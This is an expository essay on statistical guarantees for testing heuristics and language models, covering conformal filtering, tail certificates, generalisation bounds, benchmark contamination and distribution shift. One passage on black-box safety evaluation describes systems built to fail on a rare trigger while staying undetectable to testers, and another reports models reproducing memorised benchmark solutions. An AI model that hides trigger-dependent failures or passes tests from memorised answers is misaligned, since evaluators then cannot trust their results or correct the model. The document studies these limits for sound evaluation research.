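A language model's answer to an open question has no list of possible labels and no natural margin of error, so one approach is to delete doubtful parts of the answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* for models that receive a reference text along with the question. A program splits each answer into separate claims and scores them for factuality. For each calibration question, the tester finds the lowest threshold above which all the claims are true, then picks one threshold from the sorted list of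 these values as before. With α = 0.1, the probability that the filtered answer to a new question contains no false claim is at least 90%.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Chen and colleagues found on three benchmarks that filtering for high factuality often left nothing useful, so they also measured how many answers kept at least one claim and how many kept enough to answer the question. Filtering can't add needed information that the original answer lacked. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), the system instead gives one whole answer or abstains, and the method controls the error rate among the answers the system gives. This is closer to what the law firm wants, since it would rather have no summary than one it can't use.

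Here too, a guarantee that holds on average over inputs can fail for some kinds of input. In an experiment in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), standard filtering calibrated jointly on questions about inventions and landmarks met its target overall but not within each category. A version that adapts the threshold to the question came close to the target in both categories.

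When a language model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, the steps are not exchangeable because each action changes what the agent sees next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that calibrating each step separately gives no guarantee for the whole task. Even if a 95% guarantee held at each of 20 steps, every run could contain an error, because the 5% of runs that fail could be different at each step. To get a guarantee for whole tasks, a tester can treat each complete task as one case, but this requires many more runs.

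### TAILOR and the worst 5% of differences

The search that produced c12 ranked programs by their average score. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, found that such searches can produce heuristics that perform badly in the tail. They propose TAILOR, which directs the search at the tail and then certifies the result with a random sample.

In Karimi and colleagues' main example, requests arrive one at a time at a graphics processor. Each has a value and would take up part of a batch with fixed capacity, and the heuristic must accept or reject it before the number of later requests is known. Karimi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write candidate programs, using two days of request records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and tested the resulting programs on five later days. When the search rewarded average improvement over a first-come, first-served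 baseline, it produced programs that reject low-value requests to leave room for better ones. These programs do well on long streams of requests, but a short stream can end with much of the batch empty.

| What the search rewarded | Average gain over baseline | Streams worse than baseline | Average over the worst 5% of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from baseline | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
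| Average score, with hard inputs added (RAISE) | 35.5% | 7.4% | 8.6% worse |
| 95th percentile of the difference | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% better |
| Average of the worst 5% of differences (TAILOR) | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% better |

The figures are means over five searches. With TAILOR, the new program almost never does worse than the baseline on a stream, but its average gain falls by more than half. An existing human-designed rule that also limits rejections gained 6.2% on average and never did worse than the baseline. In two other case studies, packing virtual machines and placing servers, TAILOR did better both on average and in the tail.

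TAILOR uses a paired comparison and subtracts the baseline's cost on each workload from the candidate's, so a negative difference is an improvement. It then averages the worst 5% of these differences, a quantity known in finance as conditional value at risk. If this average is negative over the whole target distribution, the candidate also has a better tail relative to the optimum, which nobody has to compute. The reason is that on every workload

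candidate − optimum = (baseline − optimum) + difference

On the 5% of workloads where the candidate is furthest from the optimum, the baseline's average gap can't be larger than its average gap on its own worst 5%. The average difference there, the candidate's gap minus the baseline's, can't be larger than the average of the worst 5% of differences. So if the baseline, Best Fit, uses an average of 12 bins more than the optimum on its worst 5% of workloads, and the worst 5% of differences average −1 bin, the candidate uses an average of at most 11 more than the optimum on its own worst 5%. The candidate is also better on average over all workloads, because the average of all the differences can't exceed the average of the worst 5%.

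A candidate that only ties with the baseline on 5% of workloads cannot meet this condition, because the worst 5% of differences then average zero or more. Before searching, TAILOR therefore estimates how often the baseline already matches a lower bound on the optimum and so cannot be beaten. In a job-scheduling benchmark, the baseline matched the bound on 35.5% of workloads. No candidate could have earned a certificate, so Karimi and colleagues did not run the search.

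### From 28,000 workloads to a certificate

A negative average in the sample is not enough, because the sample may contain none of the rare workloads on which the candidate does very badly. Karimi and colleagues allow for this with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits the sampling error across an entire distribution. For n independent workloads, the probability that the sample overstates the share of results below even one value by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). At 99% confidence, ε = 0.01 requires 23,026 workloads. They used about 28,000 held-out workloads per benchmark, which gives an ε of about 0.009.

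In the least favourable case, then, 0.9% of all workloads could be worse than anything in the sample. This is nearly a fifth of the worst 5%. The bound assumes that on all of these the candidate does as badly as it possibly can, losing an amount M to the baseline:

upper bound = (4.1/5) × (observed average of the worst 4.1%) + (0.9/5) × M

A negative result certifies the candidate. For example, if the worst 4.1% of observed differences average a gain of 6 bins, M must be at most about 27 bins.

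M can't be estimated from the sample and has to be derived from the program or from the limits of the problem. If the whole workload is known in advance, a program can use the baseline as a fallback, which makes M zero. For the request streams, Karimi and colleagues calculated the largest possible loss exactly, because each program's decisions depended on only a few quantities readable in its code. With an opaque network and no fallback, they would have had to use a much cruder limit. Two of the five server-placement programs show the effect of a crude limit. They did not compare their results with the baseline's, so the best available M was 134,000 units of distance. The upper bound reached 372% of the baseline's average cost, even though the observed average of the worst 5% was negative for all five programs.

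Of 35 searches, five on each of seven problems, 24 produced a certified heuristic. All five succeeded on the request streams, on the packing of virtual machines and on an offline form of bin packing with two resources. Four succeeded on network traffic, three on server placement and two on a matching problem. In the online form of two-resource packing, the candidates improved the average, but none of the five was certified. Other models, search methods and objectives also failed on this problem, so it is unclear whether a certifiable heuristic exists for it.

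The five certificates for virtual machines rest on an exact count with no sampling error, because that benchmark is a finite set of 15 machine groups over 96 hours and Karimi and colleagues ran every instance. On the benchmarks they sampled, 19 of 30 searches produced a certificate. The 99% applies to each candidate separately, so the expected number of false certificates across 30 candidates is at most 0.3.

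A certificate can greatly understate the improvement. Karimi and colleagues solved 28,000 small server-placement instances to optimality as a check. The baseline's average gap from the optimum on its worst 5% of instances was 2,173. The five programs reduced this gap by 1,685 to 2,157, but the paired differences guaranteed reductions of only 6 to 28. The guarantees are this small because the workloads on which the baseline is furthest from the optimum are mostly not the ones on which the new program gains least.

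They also tried a search reward based on reducing the largest gap that a tool called MetaEase could find on small instances, where the optimum is feasible to compute. The improvement did not reliably carry over to larger workloads. On network traffic, this approach did about as well as TAILOR, but on the matching problem it produced heuristics with a much worse tail than the baseline. In online two-resource packing, its heuristics did worse than the baseline on 11% of held-out workloads, compared with 0.08% for TAILOR's.

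A certificate covers only the quantity the tester scored. TAILOR rejected candidates that ran too slowly on the training workloads, but most of those it kept still exceeded the 5-millisecond limit on unseen server-placement workloads. A scheduler that needs an answer within that time could not use them, however good their placements were. Karimi and colleagues suggest including running time in the objective. The certificates are also relative to a baseline, so finding the better of two heuristics that both beat Best Fit still requires comparing them directly.

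### Conditions that all the bounds share

All these bounds require independent draws, except conformal prediction, which requires only exchangeability. A thousand loads from ten customers may contain little more information than ten loads if each customer always orders the same things. The Azure test streams come from five days of traffic, so anything unusual about those days could affect many streams at once.

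The sample must also come from the distribution the claim is about. A random sample of last year's contracts supports claims about that year's contracts, but supports claims about next year's only if the firm's work stays much the same.

The tester has to choose both the heuristic and the sample size before looking at the sample. If a workshop tries 20 versions of c12 on the same 1,000 loads and keeps the one with the fewest failures, the 3/n bound no longer applies to it. A tester who keeps drawing cases until the results look good needs a method that remains valid whenever they stop. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends such methods for repeated prompting and selective use of a model's outputs.

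Finally, the scoring must be right. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. If the law firm's lawyers notice only half of the missing clauses, finding none in 1,000 summaries gives a bound of 0.6% instead of 0.3%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, another language model decided which claims were true. They compared its labels with human ones, but the 90% guarantee still applies to the model's labels, so a false claim that the labelling model accepts counts as true.

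## Test cases that were used to build or choose the heuristic

A workshop that tests one fixed packing rule on fresh loads needs 299 passes in a row to exclude a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. Suppose a search program tries a million rules on the same 299 loads and the workshop keeps one that passes them all. If each rule fails on 3% of loads, about 110 will still pass all 299 by luck.

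### The price of choosing from many candidates

The union bound shows how many more loads the workshop needs. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. Here, each event is that a particular rule has a failure rate of at least 1% and still passes all n loads. This has a probability of at most 0.99ⁿ, so the probability that any of a million rules does it is at most 1,000,000 × 0.99ⁿ. To bring that down to 5%, the workshop needs

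n ≥ (ln 1,000,000 + ln 20) / (−ln 0.99) = 16.81 / 0.01005

or 1,673 loads. It can then keep any rule that passes them all.

The number of loads needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so ten times as many rules requires only 229 more loads. For 20 versions of c12, 597 loads are enough. The rules don't have to be independent. If they are very similar, they tend to pass or fail together, and fewer loads would be enough.

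The workshop can usually save work by setting aside 299 loads that the search never uses and running only the winning rule on them, however many rules the search tried. But if the winner fails and the workshop tries the runner-up on the same 299 loads, it is choosing between rules again and has to count the candidates.

The union bound also requires a list of candidates that doesn't depend on the sample. FunSearch writes new programs based on how earlier ones scored, so different loads would have led it to different programs. The list therefore has to include every program it might have written. c12 divides the possible leftovers, from 0 to 130, into eleven ranges and ranks the ranges, with ties allowed. There are about 4 × 10²³ rules of this form, and about 5,700 clean loads would be enough to cover any search among them. But FunSearch could have written programs of many other forms.

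### From counting rules to compressing them

Some classes of rules are infinite. For example, a hospital might predict that an operation will overrun if the patient is older than some threshold, which can be any number. But on 100 patients of different ages, these rules can produce only 101 different sets of predictions. Learning theorists therefore count the sets of predictions instead of the rules. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For age thresholds it is 1, because no rule can flag the younger of two patients without also flagging the older. If the dimension is d, the number of sets of predictions on n inputs grows no faster than roughly nᵈ, and the number of cases needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to d.

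This doesn't help with large neural networks. If each parameter (a number that training adjusts) takes 16 bits, a network with a billion parameters has 2¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and the union bound would require about 1.1 trillion clean cases. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that tighter arithmetic alone would not fix this. They trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned the labels perfectly. On new pictures with random labels, such a network can do no better than chance. Any bound that depends only on the type of network and the number of training cases must allow for this outcome, so it is also useless when the labels are real. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes bounds based on VC dimension as often vacuous for modern networks, meaning they rule out nothing of interest.

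A more useful approach treats the rules unequally. The union bound gives every rule the same share of the permitted 5% error. The tester can instead give rule h a share P(h), as long as the shares add up to at most 1 and don't depend on the data. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

true loss − sample loss ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A common choice is P(h) = 2⁻ᵇ, where b is the number of bits needed to write the rule in a format fixed beforehand, so simpler rules get tighter bounds. In the workshop's test, each extra bit requires about 69 more clean loads, so a rule of 50 characters, or 400 bits, needs about 28,000.

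This is called a compression bound. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extends the idea to rules drawn at random from a distribution produced by training. The penalty then depends on how far that distribution is from the one fixed before training. These bounds are attractive for opaque systems because nobody has to understand the rule or know how the search found it. But someone has to compress the model's weights, so a user who can only send questions to the model can't compute the bound.

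### How tight the bounds for language models are

Language models are trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Early compression bounds for them counted each training document as one case and were vacuous for models with billions of parameters. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) instead counted tokens, which are far more numerous, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

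Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened this approach and gave a worked example of a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per parameter and weights compressed to 3 bits each. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The model's average loss on the training text is about 2 (a typical probability of 14%), its guaranteed loss is about 3.8 (2%), and random guessing would give about 11 (1 in 50,000). *Requential Coding* (2026) reports substantially better bounds from a different way of encoding the model.

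A "non-vacuous" guarantee can be very weak. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), the small language model GPT-2 Small has a measured loss of 7.37 bits per token and a guaranteed loss of at most 14.84, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. Finzi and colleagues' bound also covers only next-token prediction in contexts from the training text, so a law firm can't use it to judge whether a contract summary will be complete.

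In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bounded the share of tasks that a model gets right, which is closer to what users want. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and trained it further on mathematics, programming, general knowledge or database queries. Only the change to the weights counts towards the penalty, because the theorem treats the original model as fixed. To make that change small enough, they trained one copy in the usual way and used it to teach a second copy with very few adjustable numbers, then rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. The second copy kept 84% to 97% of the first one's accuracy.

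The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above that of the original model. These are strong results, but they depend on extreme compression and a great deal of data. Even with about 456,000 mathematics questions, the change to the model can take up only about a kilobyte if the penalty is to stay at 7 or 8 points. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has shown that this much compression is possible without losing accuracy in models hundreds of times larger.

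Fresh questions, if available, are much better evidence. With 4,096 of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound 1.9 percentage points below the measured accuracy, and the tester doesn't have to compress anything. The compression bound also requires that the original model not depend on the training questions. Zhu and colleagues built their question sets from existing datasets, so if some of the questions were in Qwen3.5-4B's earlier training data, the theorem would not strictly apply.

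### Whether any method can be better in general

A "no-free-lunch theorem" by the physicist David Wolpert seems to contradict all of these bounds. Suppose four inputs each have a right answer of yes or no, and a rule is right on three of them. If every combination of right answers is equally likely, the rule still has only a 50% chance of being right on the fourth. The same is true for any number of unseen inputs and any way of learning from the seen ones. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) presents the theorem as showing that all classifiers perform equally well on average over all distributions.

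The theorem also applies to choosing a heuristic by its test record. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert compares two scientists, one who picks the algorithm that did best on held-out data and one who picks the algorithm that did worst. Averaged over all possible truths, both choices do equally well on unseen inputs. Preferring the algorithm with the better record therefore requires an assumption about which truths are likely.

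But the union bound holds whatever the right answers are, even if they follow no pattern. If each right answer were set by a coin flip, the chance that at least one of a million fixed rules would get all 1,673 different test cases right would be at most 10⁶ × 2⁻¹⁶⁷³, or about 10⁻⁴⁹⁸. The workshop could then learn nothing about unseen inputs from a clean record, but it would almost never get such a record. The bound limits how often a tester will be misled, whereas Wolpert's theorem averages over possible sets of right answers, nearly all of which have no pattern.

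Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald give a more general answer in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022). The theorems treat a learning algorithm as working from data alone, so any preference for some patterns over others is a bias that needs justifying. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms also take as input a model class that the user chooses for each problem. Learning theory can then guarantee that the algorithm will probably do almost as well as the best rule in that class, whatever the truth is.

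I find this convincing as far as the algorithm is concerned, but the user still has to choose the class.

The test results partly support that choice for c12, because the best scores would have been poor if no rule of the form FunSearch explored could pack well. The results can't show that future loads will come from the same source, which is Hume's problem of induction again.

### When the model may have seen the test

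Large language models train on so much of the internet that a tester often can't tell whether the test questions were in the training data. Talwar studies what the tester can then learn from the model's answers alone.

Two models can both memorise the right answers to all n test questions, while on every other question one is always right and the other always wrong. Their test results are identical, so the tester has to give both the same estimated error rate. But their true error rates differ by U, the probability that a new question is not among the n, so the estimate must be wrong by at least U/2 for one of them. The tester can therefore rely on the estimate only if U is small, meaning that the n test questions make up nearly all of actual use. Random loads of 120 items practically never repeat, so a model's results on loads it may have memorised are almost no evidence of how it will do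 on new ones.

Some tasks do meet the condition. Users of a transit agency's chatbot will often ask how much a monthly pass costs. The tester should include this question even if it appears all over the internet, because passengers need the right answer whether or not the chatbot memorised it. Removing every question that the model might have seen would make the test less representative. Word frequencies are similarly concentrated. In a collection of Reddit posts with 4.2 billion words, 3.46 million of them distinct, the 1,000 most common words account for nearly three quarters of the text, and the 10,000 most common for nearly 93%. A tester could therefore evaluate how well a program pronounces English words by checking a moderate number of them.

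Talwar also cites a finding that over 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 tasks. This is weaker support, because two prompts in the same task can need different answers, and a model may have memorised only one of them.

Even when the condition holds, a test needs far more cases if the model may have memorised them. Suppose all use consists of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the tester wants to estimate the error rate to within three percentage points at 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,050 fresh cases are enough, but Talwar's theorem requires about 15 million if the model may have seen them. This is because the model could make its errors on questions that happen to be rarer in the sample than in actual use. Talwar proves that the number of cases has to grow with the number of possible questions.

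The tester can detect memorised answers by running the model on new inputs, even without knowing the right answers for them. Suppose the true function is 7x modulo 101, and a model has memorised that the answer at x = 1 is 7 but returns 8x everywhere else, so it passes a test at x = 1. Self-correction computes the answer at 1 from two other inputs, as P(1 + r) − P(r), and for nearly every r this gives 8 instead of the correct 7. Talwar shows that this works for several classes of functions, but the tester still needs enough known answers to identify the right function in the class. For most uses of language models, nobody knows of a suitable class. Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice test is a rough substitute, and it has significantly lowered the scores of several models.

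### Leaked answers and faulty tests

These problems arose in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. In each task, a model gets a description of a fault and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some tasks or their published solutions from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. In another task, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the later version of the software that introduced it.

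OpenAI had another model, GPT-5, try to extract this information over up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the solution and could have revealed it, so OpenAI used a separate model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. The audit shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

Some of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the task description, and others checked for features that the description didn't ask for. The roughly 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If a model can't solve them without inside knowledge, it can't score much higher than 84% legitimately, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

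OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The estimate is based on a human-supervised automated review, which identified 200 broken tasks, and a review by human engineers, which identified 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If the 30% estimate is right, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of these passes may be undeserved, because some of the tests accept incomplete solutions.

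FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had similar trouble even though most of its problems were kept private. Epoch AI had estimated from second reviews of a random subsample that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. The earlier reviewers had probably missed most of the errors, so a random sample could not give a good estimate of the error rate.

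The FrontierMath questions also weren't fully private. OpenAI commissioned 300 of them and has their statements and solutions, except for 50 that were held back, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the questions, but an outsider can't assume that its models weren't trained on them.

### Whether old benchmarks still rank models correctly

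People often defend reused benchmarks by saying that they still show which model is better. Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on new pictures. Talwar reports that accuracy was noticeably lower than on the existing benchmark, but the models ranked in largely the same order. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction, but rankings seem to have stayed broadly similar there too.

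This supports a claim that one model beats another, but not one about how often either will fail. The ranking can also be wrong if only some of the models were trained on the test cases. This risk was lower for image classifiers that were all trained on the same standard pictures than for language models whose developers each collect their own data.

The results for image classifiers also suggest that the union bound often overstates the harm from reusing test cases. Researchers had chosen between models on the same test pictures for years, and the models still ranked in the same order on new ones. Some researchers attribute the lower accuracy on the new pictures to differences between the two sets, even though both were collected by the same procedure. If they are right, a fresh test set would not have prevented the drop.

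## Inputs in use that the test sample did not represent

Suppose a workshop gives c12 a load of 19,200 items of size 1. They fit exactly into 128 bins of capacity 150, and Best Fit packs them that way. c12 puts 128 items in the first bin, which leaves 22 units. Adding another item would leave 21, and c12 scores that slightly lower than starting an empty bin, so it starts a new one. It repeats this with every later bin and uses 150 bins in total, 17% more than necessary.

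On the loads it was built for, c12 uses about 2% fewer bins than Best Fit. The tests were valid, and any statistical bound based on them still holds for loads of that kind, but the tests included no item smaller than 20. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the distribution of the test inputs and the target distribution.

c12 does no better on a longer load of small items. Herrmann and Pallez show that rules of this type can use c/(c − b) times as many bins as necessary on small items, where c is the capacity and b is the smallest gap the rule will leave when the fit is not tight. For c12, c is 150 and b is 22, so the ratio is again 150/128. Some small sizes are worse because c12 stops filling each bin even earlier. With items of size 10, it puts 12 in each bin instead of 15 and uses 25% more bins.

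*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that the learned rule "generalizes" from the 120-item loads used in the search to longer ones. The item sizes in all of those loads fell in the same range, so the result doesn't extend to other sizes.

### Ten packing rules on twelve datasets

Sim and colleagues tested five machine-found rules and five human-designed ones on 6,064 loads from 12 datasets. They left out the two benchmark sets that matched the loads used to develop the machine-found rules. Bin capacities ranged from 50 to 1.5 million.

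Best Fit came first overall, with the best or joint best average on all but two datasets. The FunSearch rule c12, which Sim and colleagues call FS1, came second without winning any dataset outright. Another FunSearch rule, FS2, won one dataset but came eighth overall.

FunSearch had also produced a rule for item sizes that follow a Weibull distribution, which in this case was hump-shaped with most sizes around 40. With 5,000 such items and bins of capacity 100, the rule used only 0.68% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 3.98% for Best Fit. But in Sim and colleagues' tests, it came last on every dataset, and its overall excess over the lower bound was almost 20 times Best Fit's. However, another rule developed on Weibull data, called EoC, came fourth overall and had the best average on the only Weibull dataset.

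c12's second place is weaker evidence for its learned thresholds than it seems. If a bin holds thousands of units, almost every placement leaves more than 21, and c12 then behaves almost exactly like First Fit, an old human-designed rule that uses the first bin with room. Its good results on datasets with large bins probably owe more to this than to anything FunSearch discovered.

The overall ranking also depends on how the results from the datasets are combined. Sim and colleagues added together the average excess from each dataset, so a dataset of 10 loads counted as much as one of 3,840. A workshop should give more weight to the dataset that most resembles its own orders.

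*RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a newer experiment. The experiment used EoH, a search system, to develop a rule on five Weibull loads, then tested the rule on five other size distributions. With 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200, the rule's average waste was 4.78%, compared with 1.95% for Best Fit.

### Instance space analysis

Overall averages do not show which loads a rule packs well. Smith-Miles and Muñoz describe a way to map this in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*. The tester runs several algorithms on a large collection of inputs and records numerical features of each input that might affect its difficulty. For a packing load, these could include the number of items and the share of items smaller than 20. A program picks the features most closely related to performance and uses them to place each input on a plane, so that performance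 changes as steadily as possible from one side to the other.

The tester then marks each algorithm's footprint, the region where the results suggest it performs well. A footprint is more convincing if it contains many test inputs and few bad results. The highest and lowest possible values of the features set the map's outer boundary. If there are large gaps inside this boundary, the tester generates inputs to fill them and repeats the analysis. According to *instancespace* (2025), which presents a Python package for this method, researchers have applied the method to problems as different as autonomous driving and sports timetabling.

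The method requires only inputs and results, so it also works for opaque systems. But a footprint is a prediction about untested inputs based on nearby tested ones, and the choice of features determines which inputs are nearby. If the tester leaves out every feature related to the smallest items, loads that c12 packs badly can land in the middle of its footprint. The map would show a problem there only if the tester had tried some of those loads.

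Sim and colleagues made a map of this kind for the packing rules. For each rule, they had a program rearrange the items in a load until that rule beat all the others. They collected 100 such loads for every rule except Next Fit, which keeps only one bin open and never beat all the others. Loads won by machine-found rules were mostly in a different part of the map from those won by human-designed rules.

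They also ran each rule on the 800 loads that other rules had won. c12 came within 1% of the winner on 20% of them and Best Fit on 12%, while FunSearch's Weibull rule did not come within 5% on any. This reverses the order of c12 and Best Fit in the benchmark study, probably because all these loads had item sizes between 20 and 100, the range c12 was built for. A program had selected each load to favour one rule, so the percentages aren't success rates for ordinary loads with item sizes in that range.

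### Failures that are rare in testing and common in use

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculated how misleading a test record can be when failures depend on a condition that is much rarer in testing than in use. One example in the paper is a self-driving car that is tested in very little snow and then used in a snowy region.

Call the condition the trigger. It has probability ε in testing and at least δ in use, and it raises the average loss by L, where losses lie between 0 and 1. Compare a system with this fault to a safe one that behaves identically whenever the trigger is absent. After m random tests, any method of estimating the loss in use has an expected error of at least

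(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

for one of the two systems.

As with models that may have memorised a test, two different systems can produce the same record. This happens when no test includes the trigger, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. The two systems' true losses differ by at least δL, so any single estimate based on that record is off by at least δL/2 on average over the two. This argument gives a bound twice as high as Srivastava's, whose proof uses a cruder step.

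Suppose it snows on one test drive in 10,000. A tester who makes 1,000 drives has a chance of

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

of seeing no snow at all. If the car fails whenever it snows, and the buyer lives where it snows on one drive in ten, the failure rate in use is 10%. The rule of three gives the tester a bound of 0.3%. This is correct for the roads in the test, but the buyer's failure rate is more than 30 times as high.

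If it snows on one in 10,000 test drives, the tester needs about 30,000 drives (ln 20 / 0.0001) to have a 95% chance of seeing snow at least once. The tester would learn about the fault from a failure on a snowy drive, but not how often it snows where the buyer lives.

The bound matters for conditions that nobody has thought of, since a tester who thinks of snow can drive the car in snow and find the fault on the first drive. Srivastava also considers testers who choose each input after seeing the earlier results. If the trigger inputs are scattered without any pattern, m tests still have at most an mε chance of hitting one. But in this construction the trigger is, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so the guaranteed error is tiny, about 0.002 percentage points with ε = 1/10,000, L = 1 and 1,000 tests. Srivastava argues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some systems could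 fail constantly in use while no black-box tester with realistic computing power could find the fault.

These worst-case results show that such systems can exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them. c12 is a real but milder example. Loads made up of items smaller than 20 had probability zero in its test distribution, so more tests from that distribution would never have included one.

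### What access to the internals could add

Anyone who reads c12's code can work out what it does with small items. For neural networks, Srivastava considers a probe, which detects the trigger from the network's internal activity. A tester who also has a sample of inputs from actual use can apply the probe to estimate how common the trigger is in use. The number of inputs needed depends on the probe's accuracy and the desired precision, but not on how rare the trigger was in testing.

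A tester can use a probe to estimate the loss in use only if the fault depends on a condition that is either present or absent, and the tester knows how often the probe is wrong in each case. Someone also has to check the system's answers on enough inputs with the condition to find out how bad they are. If the tester can check the answers on a random sample of inputs from actual use, they can estimate the loss without a probe. A probe is therefore most useful where inputs are easy to collect but answers are hard to check.

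Srivastava's exact sample size is unreliable because his correction for the probe's mistakes is wrong in general. Suppose the trigger is present in 10% of inputs, the system fails on exactly those inputs, and the probe is right 90% of the time. Even with unlimited data, the correction gives a failure rate of 56% on the trigger inputs instead of 100%.

### Reweighting the test results

If the tester knows exactly how the inputs in use differ from the test inputs, arithmetic can correct the estimate. Suppose a hospital tests a network on 900 routine scans and 100 emergency scans. The network gets 9 routine scans and 5 emergency scans wrong, so its error rate is 1.4%. At a second hospital, 60% of scans are routine and 40% are emergencies. If the network's error rate on each type of scan is the same there, the corrected estimate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%.

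Each test result gets a weight equal to the probability of that type of scan in use divided by its share of the test. This is 60/90, or 2/3, for routine scans and 40/10, or 4, for emergencies. The estimated error rate at the second hospital is

(9 × 2/3 + 5 × 4) / 1,000 = 2.6%

This estimate depends so heavily on the 100 emergency scans that it is only about as precise as one from 320 random scans at the second hospital.

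The method assumes that the network is equally accurate on emergency scans in both hospitals. This could easily be false, for example if the second hospital uses an older scanner for emergencies. The method also requires every type of input that occurs in use to occur in the test, so it can't be used for c12 or very small items, which have no test results to reweight. In the car example, the test does include snowy drives, but each would get a weight of 0.1/0.0001, or 1,000, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on a few drives.

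A workshop that knows its new distribution may do better by choosing a new rule. Herrmann and Pallez turned the idea behind c12 into a family of rules with two adjustable thresholds. When they chose the thresholds separately for each distribution, the best of these rules beat Best Fit and the machine-found rules on all the distributions they tried. Choosing the thresholds took a few minutes on a laptop. But they point out that the approach needs long loads and few small items.

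### Bounds for a limited shift

A tester who knows only that the shift between test inputs and inputs in use is small can still bound the average loss in use. Let τ be the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the average loss in use can exceed the average loss in testing by at most τ. For example, if a system fails on 1% of test inputs and τ is 2%, it fails on at most 3% of inputs in use.

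For inputs as varied as contracts or scans, nobody can measure τ from a realistic sample, because there are too many possible events. Domain-adaptation theory, developed by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, uses a distance between the two distributions that counts only the differences that matter to the class of rules under consideration. The error in use is at most the sum of the error in testing, this distance, and the total error that the best single rule in the class would make on both distributions.

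The tester can estimate this distance from unlabelled inputs, which are inputs without the right answers. The last quantity is harder to estimate because it depends on the right answers for the inputs in use. Suppose a new law makes a previously minor contract clause essential. The contracts look the same as before, so the distance is zero, but summaries that leave out the clause are now wrong. To notice the errors, the tester has to know about the new law or check some recent summaries.

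A designer can also prepare for a limited shift in the inputs while searching for a rule. The RAISE method of Liu and colleagues regularly looks for a load that the current best rule packs badly and adds it to the training loads. It considers only item-size distributions within a chosen radius of the original ones. The table gives the average waste on the five new distributions, again with 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200.

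| Rule | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 1.72% | 2.80% | 1.91% | 0.30% | 3.01% | 1.95% |
| EoH | 5.18% | 6.31% | 1.32% | 5.30% | 5.77% | 4.78% |
| RAISE, radius 0.001 | 3.81% | 4.23% | 0.82% | 3.44% | 2.00% | 2.86% |
| RAISE, radius 0.002 | 1.95% | 2.91% | 1.25% | 0.31% | 1.92% | 1.67% |
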